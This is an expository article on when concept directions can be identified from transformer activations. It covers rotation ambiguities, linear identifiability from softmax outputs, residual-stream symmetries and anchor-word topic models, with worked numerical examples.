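# When can concept directions be identified from transformer activations?

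## What does it mean for a concept direction to be identifiable?

In much of the interpretability work on language models, researchers search for concept directions, which are vectors inside the network that they take to represent one concept each, such as a sentence's tense, topic or sentiment. A concept direction is identifiable when only one direction is consistent with the data and the researcher's stated assumptions. Often, many directions satisfy the assumptions and fit the data equally well.

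### Directions in the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, networks that cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token position the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, usually with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and every layer adds its output to it. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) credits this description to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In this description, the stream is a shared channel that the layers read from and write to, and a final matrix turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token. An activation is the value of the stream at one layer and one token position. Running a model over a large body of text produces a cloud of activations, in which researchers look for directions.

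In this setting, a concept is an unobserved variable that influences the text. Most concepts are discrete, such as past or present tense, but some vary by degree, such as how formal a text is.

Researchers usually get a direction from activations in one of three ways. The first is a difference of class means, which *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes as a common approach. The researcher collects texts that express the concept and texts that do not, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The second is to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the concept's label from the activation, and use the classifier's weights as the direction. The third is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without labels to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. The set is called the dictionary,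 each vector in it is an atom, and the weights that rebuild one activation are its code. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, compares methods of all three types.

Each of these procedures returns vectors however the activations are distributed, so getting a vector back is no evidence that it was the only one possible.

### One cloud of points, many sets of axes

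In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give different distributions of the data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) takes this standard definition from a textbook by Casella and Berger.

Requiring the data distribution to determine the parameters exactly is slightly too strict for concept directions, because activations can't determine the order in which the directions are listed, and that order doesn't matter. The working definition therefore allows an ambiguity specified in advance: two parameter settings that give the same data distribution must agree up to, say, order and scale. According to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026), an identifiability claim depends on the class of models under consideration, the equivalence that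 counts as "the same answer", and sometimes the particular model that generated the data. A direction can be identifiable in a narrow class of models and not in a wider one, so saying that a method's features "are identifiable" means very little without these details.

The basic difficulty takes one line of algebra. Suppose every activation is a weighted sum of k concept directions, where the weights are the strengths of the concepts in that piece of text. Put the activations side by side as the columns of a matrix X, the directions as the columns of A, and the strengths as the columns of C. Then X = AC, and the researcher sees only X. But for any invertible k × k matrix M,

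X = AC = (AM)(M⁻¹C).

The columns of AM are a new set of directions and M⁻¹C contains their strengths, but the product of the two matrices is still AC. We therefore cannot distinguish the new directions from the old ones by measuring how well they reconstruct the activations.

Some choices of M are harmless. If M only reorders the columns, the concepts are listed in a different order. If M is diagonal, it rescales each direction, possibly flipping its sign, and the strengths change to compensate. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000), a tutorial on separating mixed signals, lists these two ambiguities and calls the sign "insignificant in most applications". Other choices of M mix concepts together. With two concepts, M can be chosen so that the new directions are a₁ and a₁ + a₂, with strengths c₁ − c₂ and c₂. The second direction then combines both concepts, and the first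 strength is the difference between the two original strengths. For a thousand concepts, M has a million entries, and only a thousand of them correspond to rescaling. If the strengths vary enough, X determines the subspace that the directions span. Choosing the axes within that subspace requires an assumption about A or C that most choices of M would break.

A two-dimensional example shows how important that assumption is. It has two concepts, formality and positivity, with strengths c₁ and c₂. Formality's direction is the horizontal axis and positivity's is the vertical axis, so an activation is the point (c₁, c₂). The two strengths are independent, each with mean zero and variance one.

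Suppose first that both strengths are Gaussian. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(c₁² + c₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin, and the cloud is round. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the strengths along the new axes are (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₂ − c₁)/√2. These are also independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. Every assumption that held for the original axes holds for the new ones, and the fit is just as exact. The same is true for a turn by any other angle.

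Now let each strength be uniform between −√3 and √3, which keeps the variance at one. The cloud is a square with its edges parallel to the two concept axes. Relative to axes rotated by 45 degrees, the square is a diamond, and the new strengths are not independent, because the second must be zero when the first reaches its maximum of √6. The rotated axes therefore violate the independence assumption. Only the original axes remain, possibly swapped or with a sign reversed, and the definition allows those changes.

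The variances and correlations are identical in the two cases. Along the turned axes of the square, the strengths are still uncorrelated and have variance one, so a method that uses only variances and correlations, such as principal component analysis, cannot find the edges. Finding them requires information about the shape of the distribution beyond its variance. One measure of that shape is kurtosis, which for a variable with mean zero and variance one is the average fourth power minus three. Kurtosis is −1.2 along an edge of the square, −0.6 along the diagonal, and zero in every direction for a Gaussian cloud. A search for the least Gaussian axis therefore succeeds on the square but fails on the round cloud. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend a search of this kind. They say that looking for edges directly would be a very poor method because it needs exactly uniform strengths and a lot of computation.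 They also note that one Gaussian component among the others does no harm; a round cross-section requires at least two.

The directions need not be at right angles. Hyvärinen and Oja mix two uniform strengths along (2, 2) and (3, 1), which turns the square into a parallelogram with edges along those two vectors. In their example, the "direction" of the first concept could mean either of two vectors. Adding (2, 2) to a point raises the first strength by one and leaves the second unchanged, but reading the first strength off a point requires an inner product with (−1/4, 3/4), which is about 63 degrees away from (2, 2). A difference of means between two groups that differ only in the first concept therefore points along (2, 2), while a probe that reads that concept exactly has weights (−1/4, 3/4). These results are consistent because the matrix A determines both vectors, the first as a column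 of A and the second as a row of its inverse. A disagreement between a probe and a difference of means therefore does not by itself show that the concept lacks a unique direction.

Discrete concepts have the same problem, even without rotation. Squires and Ravikumar give a small example in which the observed feature is u or v, each with probability 1/2. In one explanation, a hidden concept with two equally likely values completely determines the feature. In another, the hidden concept takes its first value with probability 3/4 and its second with probability 1/4. The first value produces u two thirds of the time and v one third of the time, while the second always produces v. Both explanations give u and v equal probability, but observing v reveals the hidden value under the first and leaves even odds between the two values under the second. Relabelling the hidden values doesn't remove this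 difference.

### Three distinctions

People use the word "identifiable" for claims of quite different strength. Three pairs of ideas are easy to run together.

Structural identifiability means that the recovered directions are those of the process that generated the data. Run-to-run identifiability means that independent runs of the same method give the same directions, whether or not these are the true ones. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues call the second property "statistical identifiability" and note that earlier work generally did not separate the two. Structural identifiability implies run-to-run identifiability, because runs that all recover the true directions agree with one another. The reverse is not true. In their example, everyone who fits a straight line to data that follow a curve gets the same line, with enough data, even though the true relationship is not linear. A difference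 of means has much the same problem. Two people who subtract the same averages get the same vector, which includes the contribution of anything else that happened to separate their two groups of texts.

Anyone can check whether two runs agree, but nobody has the true concepts of a language model to compare against. For this reason, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability for SAEs as agreement between runs, which SAEs often lack in practice. They treat agreement as a prerequisite for finding the true concepts, because if two runs differ by more than the ambiguity the definition allows, at most one of them can be right.

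Identifiability does not guarantee recovery from a finite sample, because the definition assumes that the researcher knows the whole distribution of the data. Squires and Ravikumar work in this "population setting" throughout, and Nelson, Fumero and colleagues explicitly set aside finite samples and imperfect optimisation. Guaranteeing recovery also requires showing that a given algorithm finds the true parameters to a stated accuracy from a stated amount of data. Suppose the concept strengths are very nearly Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of −0.1. The axes are identifiable, since the cloud is not quite round. But an estimate of kurtosis from n points has a random error of roughly √(24/n), which at 2,400 points is as large as the kurtosis itself. If the kurtosis were −0.01, it would take 240,000 points to bring the error down to the size of the kurtosis. When the axes are not identifiable,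 as with a perfectly round cloud, more data do not help.

It also matters whether an identifiability claim concerns one trained model or two. With one model, the activations are fixed, and the question is how to split them into directions and strengths. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask when a method must find the true components, up to order and scale, given an image encoder that is already trained. Fixing the network does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied small networks trained on Boolean functions and found many incompatible explanations of the same network that all met the field's criteria, although these explanations concern algorithms and circuits rather than directions.

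Two language models trained separately have different activations, but a simple map, such as a rotation or another linear transformation, may carry one model's activations onto the other's. Finding such a map would not be enough to identify concept directions within either model, because the two could match perfectly after a rotation even if each model's activations formed a round cloud with no preferred axes. The phrase "two runs" therefore needs an explanation wherever it appears, since training an SAE twice on one model's activations tests something different from training the model itself twice.

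### What goes wrong when the answer is not unique

Researchers often want a concept direction so they can change what a model does. They read the concept strengths off an activation, change one of them, and translate the result back into an activation. Squires and Ravikumar point out that if two extractions fit equally well, the same change to a concept's strength changes the activation differently depending on which extraction is used.

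Suppose a text in the round cloud has formality 2 and positivity 1, and we set the first concept to zero. On the original axes, the activation moves from (2, 1) to (0, 1), which removes the formality and leaves the positivity unchanged. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same edit moves it to (0.5, −0.5) in the original coordinates, so some formality remains and the positivity becomes negative. The data gave no reason to prefer one pair of axes over the other.

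Even the ambiguities that identifiability allows, such as a direction's length, can change the effect of some edits. Suppose a method returns a direction twice as long, with strengths half as large. Setting the concept's strength to zero has the same effect as before, but raising it by one unit moves the activation twice as far. Anyone who reports the strength of a steering vector (a vector added to activations to change what the model writes) therefore has to say how they fixed its length.

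Explanations have the same problem as edits. Leemann and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. The useful explanation is that the classifier relied on darkness, since most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have a dark background. That explanation requires a direction for darkness separate from those for pumpkins and fire. If the recovered directions blend the three, the share of the error attributed to darkness depends on which of the equally good sets of axes the method returned.

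## What does next-token training determine about a model's representations?

A language model's next-token training loss depends only on its output probabilities, so two models that give every token the same probability after every text have the same loss, even if their activations differ. Equal probabilities do constrain the last layer, where, under a mild condition, the same invertible linear map converts one model's activations into the other's for every text.

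### The softmax model and the proof

Let x be the text so far and let f(x) be the final activation, a vector of d numbers. Each token y has an unembedding vector g(y), and the model's score for y is the inner product f(x)·g(y). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_z exp(f(x)·g(z)).

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies this family of models, which includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. If a model also adds a bias to each score, we can write it in the same form by appending a constant 1 to f(x) and the bias to g(y).

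Take a second model, with functions f′ and g′ and the same dimension d, that gives the same probabilities for every text and token. Choose a reference token y₀. Dividing the probability of y by that of y₀ cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side is the same for both models, so

f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

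This is one equation per token, and f′(x) has d unknown coordinates. So pick d tokens, write their differences g(y_i) − g(y₀) as the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the second model to get L′. The d equations become

L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x).

Roeder and colleagues assume that both matrices are invertible for some choice of tokens, an assumption they call the diversity condition. Then f′(x) = B f(x), where B = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. The matrix B is invertible and does not depend on x, so the same linear map takes f(x) to f′(x) for every text. If the final activations also span the whole space, substituting Bf(x) for f′(x) in the earlier equation shows that the differences between unembedding vectors are multiplied by (Bᵀ)⁻¹.

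The diversity condition requires at least d + 1 tokens. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider this easy to satisfy, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee diversity, because all the differences could still lie in a smaller subspace, but Roeder and colleagues argue that this has probability zero when weights are randomly initialised.

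### What an invertible map leaves open

The output probabilities cannot constrain B any further. For any invertible B, replacing f with Bf and g with (Bᵀ)⁻¹g leaves every inner product, and therefore every probability, unchanged. For any two non-zero vectors, some invertible B maps the first to the second, so the theorem does not identify a particular axis.

B need not preserve angles either. Suppose B sends (c₁, c₂) to (c₁ + c₂, c₂). The direction (1, 0) stays the same, but (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), so the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.71. Other choices of B can produce any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

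Probes and steering vectors also change differently. A steering vector v is a displacement between activations, so it becomes Bv. A probe with weights w must become (Bᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same readings. If both start as (1, 0), the map above leaves the steering vector at (1, 0) and turns the probe into (1, −1). Their inner product is still 1, but their cosine drops from 1 to 0.71, so comparing them by cosine depends on a choice of geometry. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that researchers routinely make this comparison because both are stored as lists of d numbers.

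An invertible linear map B keeps parallel directions parallel and preserves the dimensions and intersections of subspaces. In the factorisation X = AC, it changes the activations to BX and the directions to BA but leaves the concept strengths C unchanged. So if an assumption about the strengths, such as independence with non-Gaussian distributions, identifies the directions in one model, it also identifies the corresponding directions in the other. But an assumption that the directions are at right angles could hold in one model and fail in the other.

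### Choosing a geometry: the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, try to supply the missing angles with a causal inner product, which makes two concepts orthogonal whenever they are causally separable, meaning roughly that either can vary without the other. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the construction as subtracting a constant vector from the unembedding vectors and then applying an invertible matrix A to them, while applying (Aᵀ)⁻¹ to the activations. The ordinary inner product can then be used for both in the new coordinates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits the causal inner product with putting probing and steering into one geometry.

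The output probabilities are the same for every choice of A, so choosing one requires a further assumption. In practice, Park, Choe and Veitch choose A to whiten the unembedding vectors, so that their covariance matrix over the vocabulary is the identity. In whitened coordinates, the inner product of two concept directions equals the covariance of the two concepts' scores across tokens. Calling separable concepts orthogonal therefore assumes that their scores are uncorrelated across the vocabulary when rare and common tokens are weighted equally.

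Whitening makes the angles reproducible. If a second model's unembedding vectors are the first's multiplied by (Bᵀ)⁻¹, the whitened versions differ by at most a rotation or reflection, so all angles agree. But whitening with a covariance that weights tokens by frequency would be just as reproducible and would generally give different angles, so reproducibility can't determine which inner product is right.

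Near-orthogonality between separable concepts is also weak evidence. Yao and colleagues cite an objection from Golechha and co-authors that near-orthogonality is common in high dimensions and that whitening can produce it. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

Without the diversity condition, two models can give identical probabilities without having linearly related activations. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three tokens whose unembedding vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of f(x) adds the same amount to every token's score, so it cancels in the softmax. A second model can add any nonlinear function of the text to that coordinate and still give the same probabilities.

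The general theorem separates the parts of the activations and unembeddings that affect the probabilities from the parts that do not. Two models have the same output distribution exactly when invertible linear maps, compatible with each other, relate the parts that affect the probabilities in one model to those in the other. The models must share a vocabulary but can have different dimensions.

Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties carry over from one equivalent model to another. One such property concerns questions appended to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?". Suppose the activation after the text and question together is a fixed linear function, plus a constant, of the activation after the text alone. Then a linear probe on the text's activation can reproduce the model's relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". If one model has this property, every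 model with the same output distribution has it too, provided the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the output. When the diversity condition holds, this requirement is always met, and the property carries over because if a matrix R relates the two activations in the first model, BRB⁻¹ relates them in the second.

Parallel word differences are another example. The log-ratio equation in the proof shows that g("easiest") − g("easy") is parallel to g("luckiest") − g("lucky") when, for every context, the log-odds within one pair are a constant multiple of the log-odds within the other. Equivalent models share this proportionality because they have the same outputs. Without diversity, however, the vectors need to be parallel only within the subspace that affects the probabilities.

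Researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the leading principal components. Large distortions outside that subspace would hide these differences in the plots, so Marconato and colleagues infer that such distortions must be small in those models, perhaps because diversity holds or because training and architecture favour some equivalent models over others. Their theorem shows which linear properties equivalent models share, but it doesn't explain why a linear property arises in the first place.

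### Nearly equal probabilities

Trained models never match each other's probabilities exactly. They also cannot match the data exactly, partly because, as Marconato and colleagues note, a softmax gives every token a positive probability, while some sequences never occur in real text. Nielsen and colleagues prove that models with nearly equal probabilities can have activations that are not nearly linearly related.

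The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two models as the average log-ratio of the first model's probabilities to the second's. In one construction, all of a model's unembedding vectors have the same length ρ, and its activations form clusters, each closest to one unembedding vector. A second model has the same clusters and vectors, but permuted so that no linear map relates the two sets of activations. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the same token for each input, and the KL divergence goes to zero while the activations stay fixed. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map relates two sets of activations, never exceeded 0.001.

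This happens because the proof of linear identifiability uses log-ratios for unlikely tokens as well as likely ones, but the KL divergence gives unlikely tokens hardly any weight. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio changes by about 6.9, but the divergence increases by only about six millionths.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Two of the classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one classifier and between automobiles and horses in the other. This example shows that models with similar test losses can have different representations. It doesn't show that this can happen when models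 have nearly identical outputs, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes.

A stricter measure of closeness between models does limit how much their representations can differ. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance from the variance of differences in log-probabilities, so that unlikely tokens count fully. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d). For the two-dimensional classifiers that threshold is 0.25, but their actual distance was about 1.55. For 4,096 dimensions the threshold would be about 0.00012.

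Experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In synthetic tasks, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues reported that representations approach linear equivalence with more data, larger networks and further training. How close two particular language models come to linear equivalence therefore has to be measured.

### Below the last layer

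The theorem concerns only the final activation, whereas interpretability researchers often extract directions from middle layers. There, a rotation of the whole residual stream can leave the model's function unchanged. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Write a layer's update as

h → h + W_out σ(W_in N(h)),

where h is the activation, N is the normalisation, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and σ stands for the nonlinear computation between them. Replace h by Qh, W_in by W_inQᵀ and W_out by QW_out. If N(Qh) = QN(h), the two rotations cancel before σ, which receives the same input as before. The layer then adds QW_outσ(W_in N(h)) to Qh, so its output is the old output multiplied by Q. Attention layers also read from and write to the stream through linear maps, so the same substitution works for them. Rotating the token embeddings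 at the start and the unembedding vectors at the end completes the change.

The result depends on the condition N(Qh) = QN(h). RMSNorm, a common normalisation, divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation preserves that number, so the condition holds for the division alone. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and the condition can then fail because a rotation mixes coordinates that have different gains. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses rotations to compress language models, therefore first absorbs the gains into the adjacent weight matrices. Its argument relies on a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues (2024).

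LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and most rotations would change that mean. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to fix this by absorbing the subtraction and the learned scaling into neighbouring linear maps, which turns the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms numerically, to about 10⁻¹⁴, that a rotation cancels when the weights are adjusted to compensate for it. Rotating the activations without changing the weights alters the function.

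RMSNorm also limits how the final activations of equivalent models can differ. Suppose two equivalent models both end in RMSNorm, with the gains absorbed into the unembedding vectors. Ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, every final activation then has length √d in both models. Since f′(x) = Bf(x), it follows that f(x)ᵀ(BᵀB − I)f(x) = 0 for every text x. If the activations are varied enough, which requires at least d(d + 1)/2 texts (about 8.4 million for d = 4,096), then BᵀB = I, so B is orthogonal and preserves angles. The theorem allows any invertible B because it treats f as an arbitrary function. Considering only models that end in RMSNorm can therefore determine the angles between activations, but not the coordinate axes.

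Even the angles between vectors inside an attention head are arbitrary. The head compares queries with keys by inner product, and in ordinary attention these inner products stay the same if the query matrix is multiplied by any invertible matrix Λ and the key matrix by (Λᵀ)⁻¹. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarities. KeyDiff could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function.

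These symmetries are exact changes to a given model. They don't show that whenever two models have the same outputs, their middle layers are related by a rotation or some other linear map. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate representations as an open problem.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's angles and coordinates are facts about that model, since it has one particular set of weights. But they argue that attributing the geometry to anything more general requires evidence that it remains stable across random seeds and training runs.

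## When can topics be recovered from word counts?

Next-token training determines a model's final activations only up to an invertible linear map, so choosing axes for them requires a further assumption. Topic models, which statisticians use to find themes in a collection of documents, have the same problem in a simpler setting, where any of several assumptions is enough to solve it. The best-known assumption is that every topic has a word no other topic uses. If the mix of topics also varies enough between documents, we can work out the topics from how often pairs of words occur together.

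### The model and its ambiguity

A topic is a probability distribution over the words of a vocabulary, and each document mixes several topics in its own proportions. For example, a newspaper article might be one half politics, one third sports and one sixth entertainment (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012, *Learning Topic Models*). To generate each word of the article, we draw a topic from these proportions and then a word from that topic, so word order doesn't matter.

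Let the columns of A be the K topics and the columns of W be the topic proportions of the documents. The columns of Ω = AW are then the word probabilities of the documents. This is the factorisation X = AC again, with topics in place of concept directions and proportions in place of strengths, but now no entry may be negative and every column must sum to one. These constraints rule out many of the matrices M that mix the columns of A, but not all. The model is not identifiable without extra conditions, as Ke, Ji and colleagues (2024) note in the review *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*.

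Suppose a vocabulary has three words, "goal", "court" and "judge", and a model gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) in the sport topic and (0, 0.25, 0.75) in the law topic. A second model has the same law topic, but its sport topic is (0.577, 0.423, 0), which never produces "judge". The first sport topic is a blend of 13/15 of the second one and 2/15 of law, so a document's word probabilities stay the same if we multiply its share of sport by 13/15 and give the rest to law. For example, a document that is half sport and half law in the first model is 43% sport and 57% law in the second, and its word probabilities are (0.25, 0.325, 0.425) in both. With shares converted this way, the two models give the same probability to every possible collection of documents, so no amount of text can show which is correct. But they differ on whether sports writing ever mentions judges and on how much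 of each document concerns sport.

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier theoretical work avoided the problem by either assuming that each document has only one topic or recovering only the subspace that the topics span. The subspace is enough to measure how similar two documents are, but it doesn't identify the topics themselves.

### Anchor words

Arora and colleagues instead assume separability, a condition that Donoho and Stodden introduced for factorising nonnegative matrices. A topic matrix is p-separable if every topic has a word with probability at least p in that topic and zero in all others. Such a word is called an anchor word. Ke and colleagues suggest "gunshot" for crime and "Nasdaq" for finance. An anchor word can be rare. Most documents about crime may never mention a gunshot, but when the word does occur, only the crime topic can have produced it.

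In the three-word example, the second model is separable because only sport produces "goal" and only law produces "judge", while in the first model both topics produce "judge". If we assume separability, we will therefore choose the second model even if the first one generated the documents.

### From pairs of words to topics

A document of a few hundred words gives a very poor estimate of its word probabilities over a vocabulary of thousands. The algorithm therefore pools counts of word pairs across all documents. Let Q_ij be the probability that two words drawn from the same document are word i and word j, and let R_kl be the probability that they come from topics k and l. Given their topics, the two words are independent, so Q = ARAᵀ.

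Dividing each row of Q by its sum gives a matrix Q̄, whose entry Q̄_ij is the probability that the second word is j given that the first is i. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*, expand this probability over the topic z₁ of the first word:

Q̄_ij = Σ_k P(z₁ = k | w₁ = i) P(w₂ = j | z₁ = k).

The last factor doesn't mention word i, because the first word tells us nothing about the second beyond what its topic already does. Now suppose the first word is s_k, the anchor word of topic k. Its topic must be k, so the sum has only one term and the anchor's row is P(w₂ = j | z₁ = k). Substituting this into the formula for an arbitrary word gives

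Q̄_i = Σ_k c_ik Q̄_{s_k}, where c_ik = P(z₁ = k | w₁ = i).

The weights c_ik are probabilities, so they are nonnegative and sum to one. Every row of Q̄ is therefore a weighted average of the anchor rows. This means the rows lie in a simplex whose corners are the anchor rows. A simplex is the set of all weighted averages of its corners, such as a triangle for three corners.

The weights give the probability of each topic given a word, whereas a topic consists of the probabilities of the words given the topic. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

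A_ik = c_ik P(w₁ = i) / Σ_j c_jk P(w₁ = j),

where P(w₁ = i) is the sum of row i of Q.

For example, suppose sport has word probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and law has (0, 0.25, 0.75), so "goal" and "judge" are anchor words. Suppose also that two words from the same document both come from sport with probability 0.4, both come from law with probability 0.4, and come from different topics with probability 0.1 for each order. The table gives the resulting rows and weights.

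| First word | Overall probability | Second word is goal, court, judge | Weight on sport | Weight on law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.25 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| court | 0.375 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| judge | 0.375 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The row for "court" is two thirds of the "goal" row plus one third of the "judge" row. Multiplying each word's weight on sport by its overall probability gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and dividing these by their total of 0.5 recovers the sport topic, (0.5, 0.5, 0). The same calculation for law gives 0, 0.125 and 0.375, which also total 0.5, so the law topic is (0, 0.25, 0.75).

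The topic proportions also have to vary between documents. If every document were half sport and half law, all three rows of Q̄ would equal the overall word probabilities (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), so there would be no corners to find even though both topics have anchor words. *Learning mixed membership models with a separable latent structure* (Ding, 2015) also notes that separability alone does not guarantee uniqueness. The usual extra assumption is that W has rank K, meaning no topic's proportions across the documents are a linear combination of the other topics' proportions.

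### Finding the anchors

The algorithm has to find the anchor words. The first provable method solved a separate linear program for each word to check whether its row was a corner, which was too slow to use. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a greedy search that starts with the row farthest from the origin, then repeatedly adds the row farthest from the subspace spanned by the rows already chosen. This works because the distance from a subspace to a point in a simplex is always greatest at a corner.

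In the example, the rows for "judge", "goal" and "court" have lengths 0.68, 0.62 and 0.58. The search starts with "judge", the longest, and then adds "goal", which is farther than "court" from the line through the origin and the "judge" row. With real data, the rows contain sampling noise and the search finds words close to the corners. The error in each new corner depends on the noise but not on errors in earlier corners, so errors don't accumulate. A final pass drops each chosen row in turn and replaces it with the row farthest from the span of the others, which improves accuracy further.

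In the newer version, the recovery step then finds, for each remaining word, the weighted average of the anchor rows closest to the word's own row, with weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. The original method instead obtained the topics by inverting a matrix. It used only the anchors' rows of Q and often produced negative probabilities when data were scarce.

The output consists of the topics A and the topic-pair matrix R, but not the exact topic proportions W of each document. Arora and colleagues point out that even someone who knew the topics could not determine a short document's proportions precisely.

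### An anchor that is not pure

Now suppose that sport is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), as in the first model, with law and the topic-pair matrix unchanged. "Judge" is no longer an anchor word, because about 12% of its occurrences come from sport. But its row is still at one end of the line of rows, with "goal" at the other, so the search selects both words and the recovery step treats "judge" as if it occurred only in law.

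The algorithm recovers law exactly, although law has the impure anchor, but it returns (0.577, 0.423, 0) for sport. An anchor for law must have zero probability in sport, so the recovery step subtracts law from sport until no "judge" is left, which also removes some of "court". The error cannot be detected from the documents, because the recovered topics reproduce Q exactly. They are the topics of the second model described at the start, which gives every collection of documents the same probability as the true model does.

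The error in the recovered topics is limited if the chosen words have only small probabilities in other topics. Suppose that, for each chosen word, we divide its probability in each wrong topic by its probability in the right one, and these ratios add up to ε. Arora and colleagues prove that if ε is below 0.1 and Q is known exactly, the absolute errors in each topic sum to at most 6ε. In the example the ratio is 0.1/0.75, or about 0.13, so the theorem doesn't apply. If sport were (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) instead, the ratio would be 0.067. The bound on the total error would then be 0.4, and the actual error would be 0.1.

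### How many documents are enough?

With V words in the vocabulary and D words per document, the theorem guarantees recovery of every entry of A to within ε if the number of documents is at least

max{ O(log V · a⁴K⁶ / (ε²p⁶γ²D)), O(log K · a²K⁴ / γ²) }.

Here a is the ratio between the average proportions of the most and least common topics, γ measures how far R is from being singular, and O(·) omits a constant factor. The bound grows only logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary. It depends much more strongly on the number of topics K and the probability p of the anchor words. When the first term is larger, doubling K or halving p multiplies the bound by 64, while halving the permitted error ε multiplies it by four.

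The sixth powers arise because the proof requires each entry of Q to be accurate to within roughly εp³γ/(a²K³). Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so the number needed grows with the inverse square of this tolerance. With 100 topics and anchor words of probability 0.01, K⁶/p⁶ is 10²⁴ before the other factors are included. The theorem therefore shows that the amount of data needed grows polynomially, but it is little help in deciding how many documents to collect.

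Later work improved these results. Bing, Bunea and Wegkamp (2019), in *A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models*, found that the error bounds of Arora and co-authors exceed the best achievable rate by at least a factor of order V^{3/2}, which is about 1.8 million for a vocabulary of 15,000. They also proved a limit on all methods. For n documents of N words each, no estimator can guarantee a total error below a constant times

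K √((|I| + K|J|) / (nN)),

where |I| is the number of anchor words and |J| the number of other words. For 295,000 articles of about 300 words, with 15,000 words in the vocabulary and 100 topics, this comes to roughly 0.13 per topic if we ignore the constant and treat almost every word as a non-anchor. The largest possible error for one topic is 2.

Ke and colleagues describe another way to reduce the error. Their method, Topic-SCORE, compresses the word frequencies with a singular value decomposition and then searches for a simplex in K − 1 dimensions instead of V. In their example of news articles on politics, finance and crime, the corners lie in a plane instead of a space with several thousand dimensions.

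### Why maximum likelihood is harder

The traditional way to fit a topic model is to find the topics that make the observed documents most probable. Arora and colleagues prove that finding these topics is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The result holds even with only two topics, and even if the topics have to be separable.

The proof turns a hard graph problem into the problem of fitting a topic model. The graph problem is to divide the vertices into two equal groups with as few edges as possible between them. Each vertex becomes a word. Each word gets a very large number of documents that contain only that word, twice, and each edge gets one document that contains the words at its two ends. The repeated-word documents ensure that the maximum-likelihood topics divide the vocabulary almost cleanly in half, and the edge documents make the likelihood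 highest when the fewest edges cross the division. A method that always found the maximum-likelihood topics could therefore be used to solve the graph problem.

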